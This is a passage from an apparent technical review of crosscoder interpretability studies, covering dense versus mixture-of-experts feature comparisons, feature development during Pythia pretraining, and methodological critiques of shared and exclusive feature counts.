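Llama and Qwen differ in both training data and design, so a difference between them could have several causes. Chaudhari and colleagues used the same data to train a mixture of experts and an ordinary transformer, called the dense model because it uses all its weights on every token. Both models had five layers and used the same number of weights per token. The data was about a billion tokens, divided equally among scientific papers, code and simple stories.

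The team trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer. Their best version combined BatchTopK with designated shared features and explained about 87% of the variance.

| Type of feature | Number | Share of those counted | How often active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% | – |
| Only in the dense model | 3,226 | 14% | Less often than shared features |
| Only in the mixture of experts | 910 | 4% | More often than shared features |

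They conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialized features. The frequencies suggest otherwise, because these features are active on more tokens, and specialized features should be active on fewer. The team did not examine what the features respond to, which could have settled the question.

The counts are also fragile. The relative decoder norms formed no clear clusters, so the number of features in each group depends on where the team drew the boundaries. Their threshold, a norm ratio of 1.67, is low, and they do not mention normalizing the activations. If the dense model's activations were 1.4 times as long overall as those of the mixture of experts, then after adjusting for scale, a feature would need to be only 1.19 times as strong in the dense model to count as exclusive to it, but 2.33 times as strong in the mixture of experts to count as exclusive to that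 model. This alone could produce more exclusive features for the dense model.

Designated shared features use a single decoder vector for both models, so they also fit separately trained models poorly. This may be why the settings that worked for fine-tuning gave poor reconstructions here.

### Following features through pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare a model with earlier versions of itself. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 snapshots of each model saved between steps 0 and 143,000 of training. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. Each feature has one decoder vector per snapshot, and the norms of these vectors show how the feature developed during training. A feature with norms of 0, 0, 0.4,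 1 and 0.9 in five successive snapshots would have started to form by the third and peaked in the fourth.

In both models, most features fell into two groups. One group already existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. The other began to form mainly around step 1,000. Before that, the models had mostly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

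Most features that emerged during training lasted, keeping a substantial norm in more than 60% of the snapshots. This is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 snapshots (66%) date from then or later.

More complex features tended to peak later. Claude rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer for particular types of feature in the larger model. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help to continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

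Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their old directions. Ge and colleagues call this a universal turning point. Part of this change may be noise, because a feature that hasn't formed yet has a very short decoder vector, whose direction means little.

The team's method depends on decoder norms, so they checked whether a small norm means a weak feature. For each snapshot, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether a feature was active. The classifier's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to detect. The check covered a small dictionary of 6,144 features.

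A feature can be present in a model without affecting what the model does. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured both presence and effect in snapshots of three models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each snapshot, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, such as "are" over "is" after a plural subject. They then divided each snapshot's effect by the total over all the snapshots compared. If the effects are 0.1 in an early snapshot and 0.3 in a late one, the late one gets 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The measure ignores the sign of the effect, so it can't distinguish a feature that helps from one that interferes.

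In Pythia, early features for word endings such as "-ists" were replaced by features for plural nouns that refer to people, and later by features for prepositions and nouns formed from verbs. Accuracy on tests of such grammar rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Step 1,000, at about 2 billion tokens, falls within this range, so the two studies roughly agree on when Pythia's features form.

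Snapshots of one model inherit weights from one another, so features that persist across them are not evidence of universality. The two Pythia sizes developed similarly, but this is weak evidence because they learned from the same data on the same schedule. The study is most relevant to universality because it found features that existed before training, which separately trained models could share without having learned anything in common.

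### What does a count of shared features prove?

The dense model and the mixture of experts shared 82% of their features, and the main DFC for Llama and Qwen had 90% shared features, but neither figure measures how alike the models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken fixed the 90% in advance by reserving 5% of the dictionary for each model. When they reserved 1% for each instead, the figure became 98% for the same two models.

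In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the feature strengths computed from one model's activation must reconstruct every model's activations, so all features are shared by construction. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a gate that learns which features to share. Training then determines which features are shared, but the result still depends on the training objective.

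An ordinary crosscoder's objective favors shared features but does not fix their proportion. The crosscoder can also label a feature as shared when the models only partly agree. For example, model A might have a feature for dogs in general and model B one for large dogs, which make up half of the examples. If the crosscoder learns one feature for all dogs, with norm 1 in A, the best norm for B is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. The relative decoder norm in the ratio form is then 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. In the team's artificial data, everything between 0.2 and 0.8 counted as shared, so this feature would count as shared even though it leaves half the variance of B's feature unexplained.

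Counts of exclusive features have the opposite bias in a DFC. If a DFC were trained on two copies of the same model, every reserved feature that was ever active would be labelled exclusive, even though neither copy has any exclusive features. Reserving features for a model also doesn't guarantee that they capture everything specific to it. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) applied DFCs to a model trained to use software tools, and some of the new ability remained in the shared features.

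Counts of shared or exclusive features are informative only when compared with a baseline. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language differs between periods and between languages, trains a second "null" crosscoder with the same settings to estimate how many specific features appear by chance. It accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many. For separately trained models, the baseline for exclusive features could be two models that differ only in their seeds. If they had nearly as many exclusive features as Llama and Qwen, most of the differences between Llama and Qwen would need no explanation specific to those two models. For shared features, the baseline could be two networks with random weights, a control that would also help when matching separate SAEs.

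### Missing a representation or missing a concept?

Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that an exclusive feature concerns how a model represents information, not what information it has. For the CCP feature, they claim only that Qwen has a direction for the party's positions with "no direct linear analogue in Llama's activation space", and that this direction affects Qwen's output. Llama might represent the same positions by combining several more general features.

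Even this narrower claim goes beyond the evidence. Llama could have a matching direction that the crosscoder placed among its shared features or left in the reconstruction error, and that the linear map failed to find. A more direct test would adapt the classifiers that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia's snapshots. Researchers would train a linear classifier to predict where Qwen's CCP feature is active from Llama's activations on the same text. If the classifier succeeded, Llama would have the information in linear form, and the models would differ in how they use it. If it failed but similar classifiers worked for typical shared features, the case that Llama lacks the representation would be much stronger.
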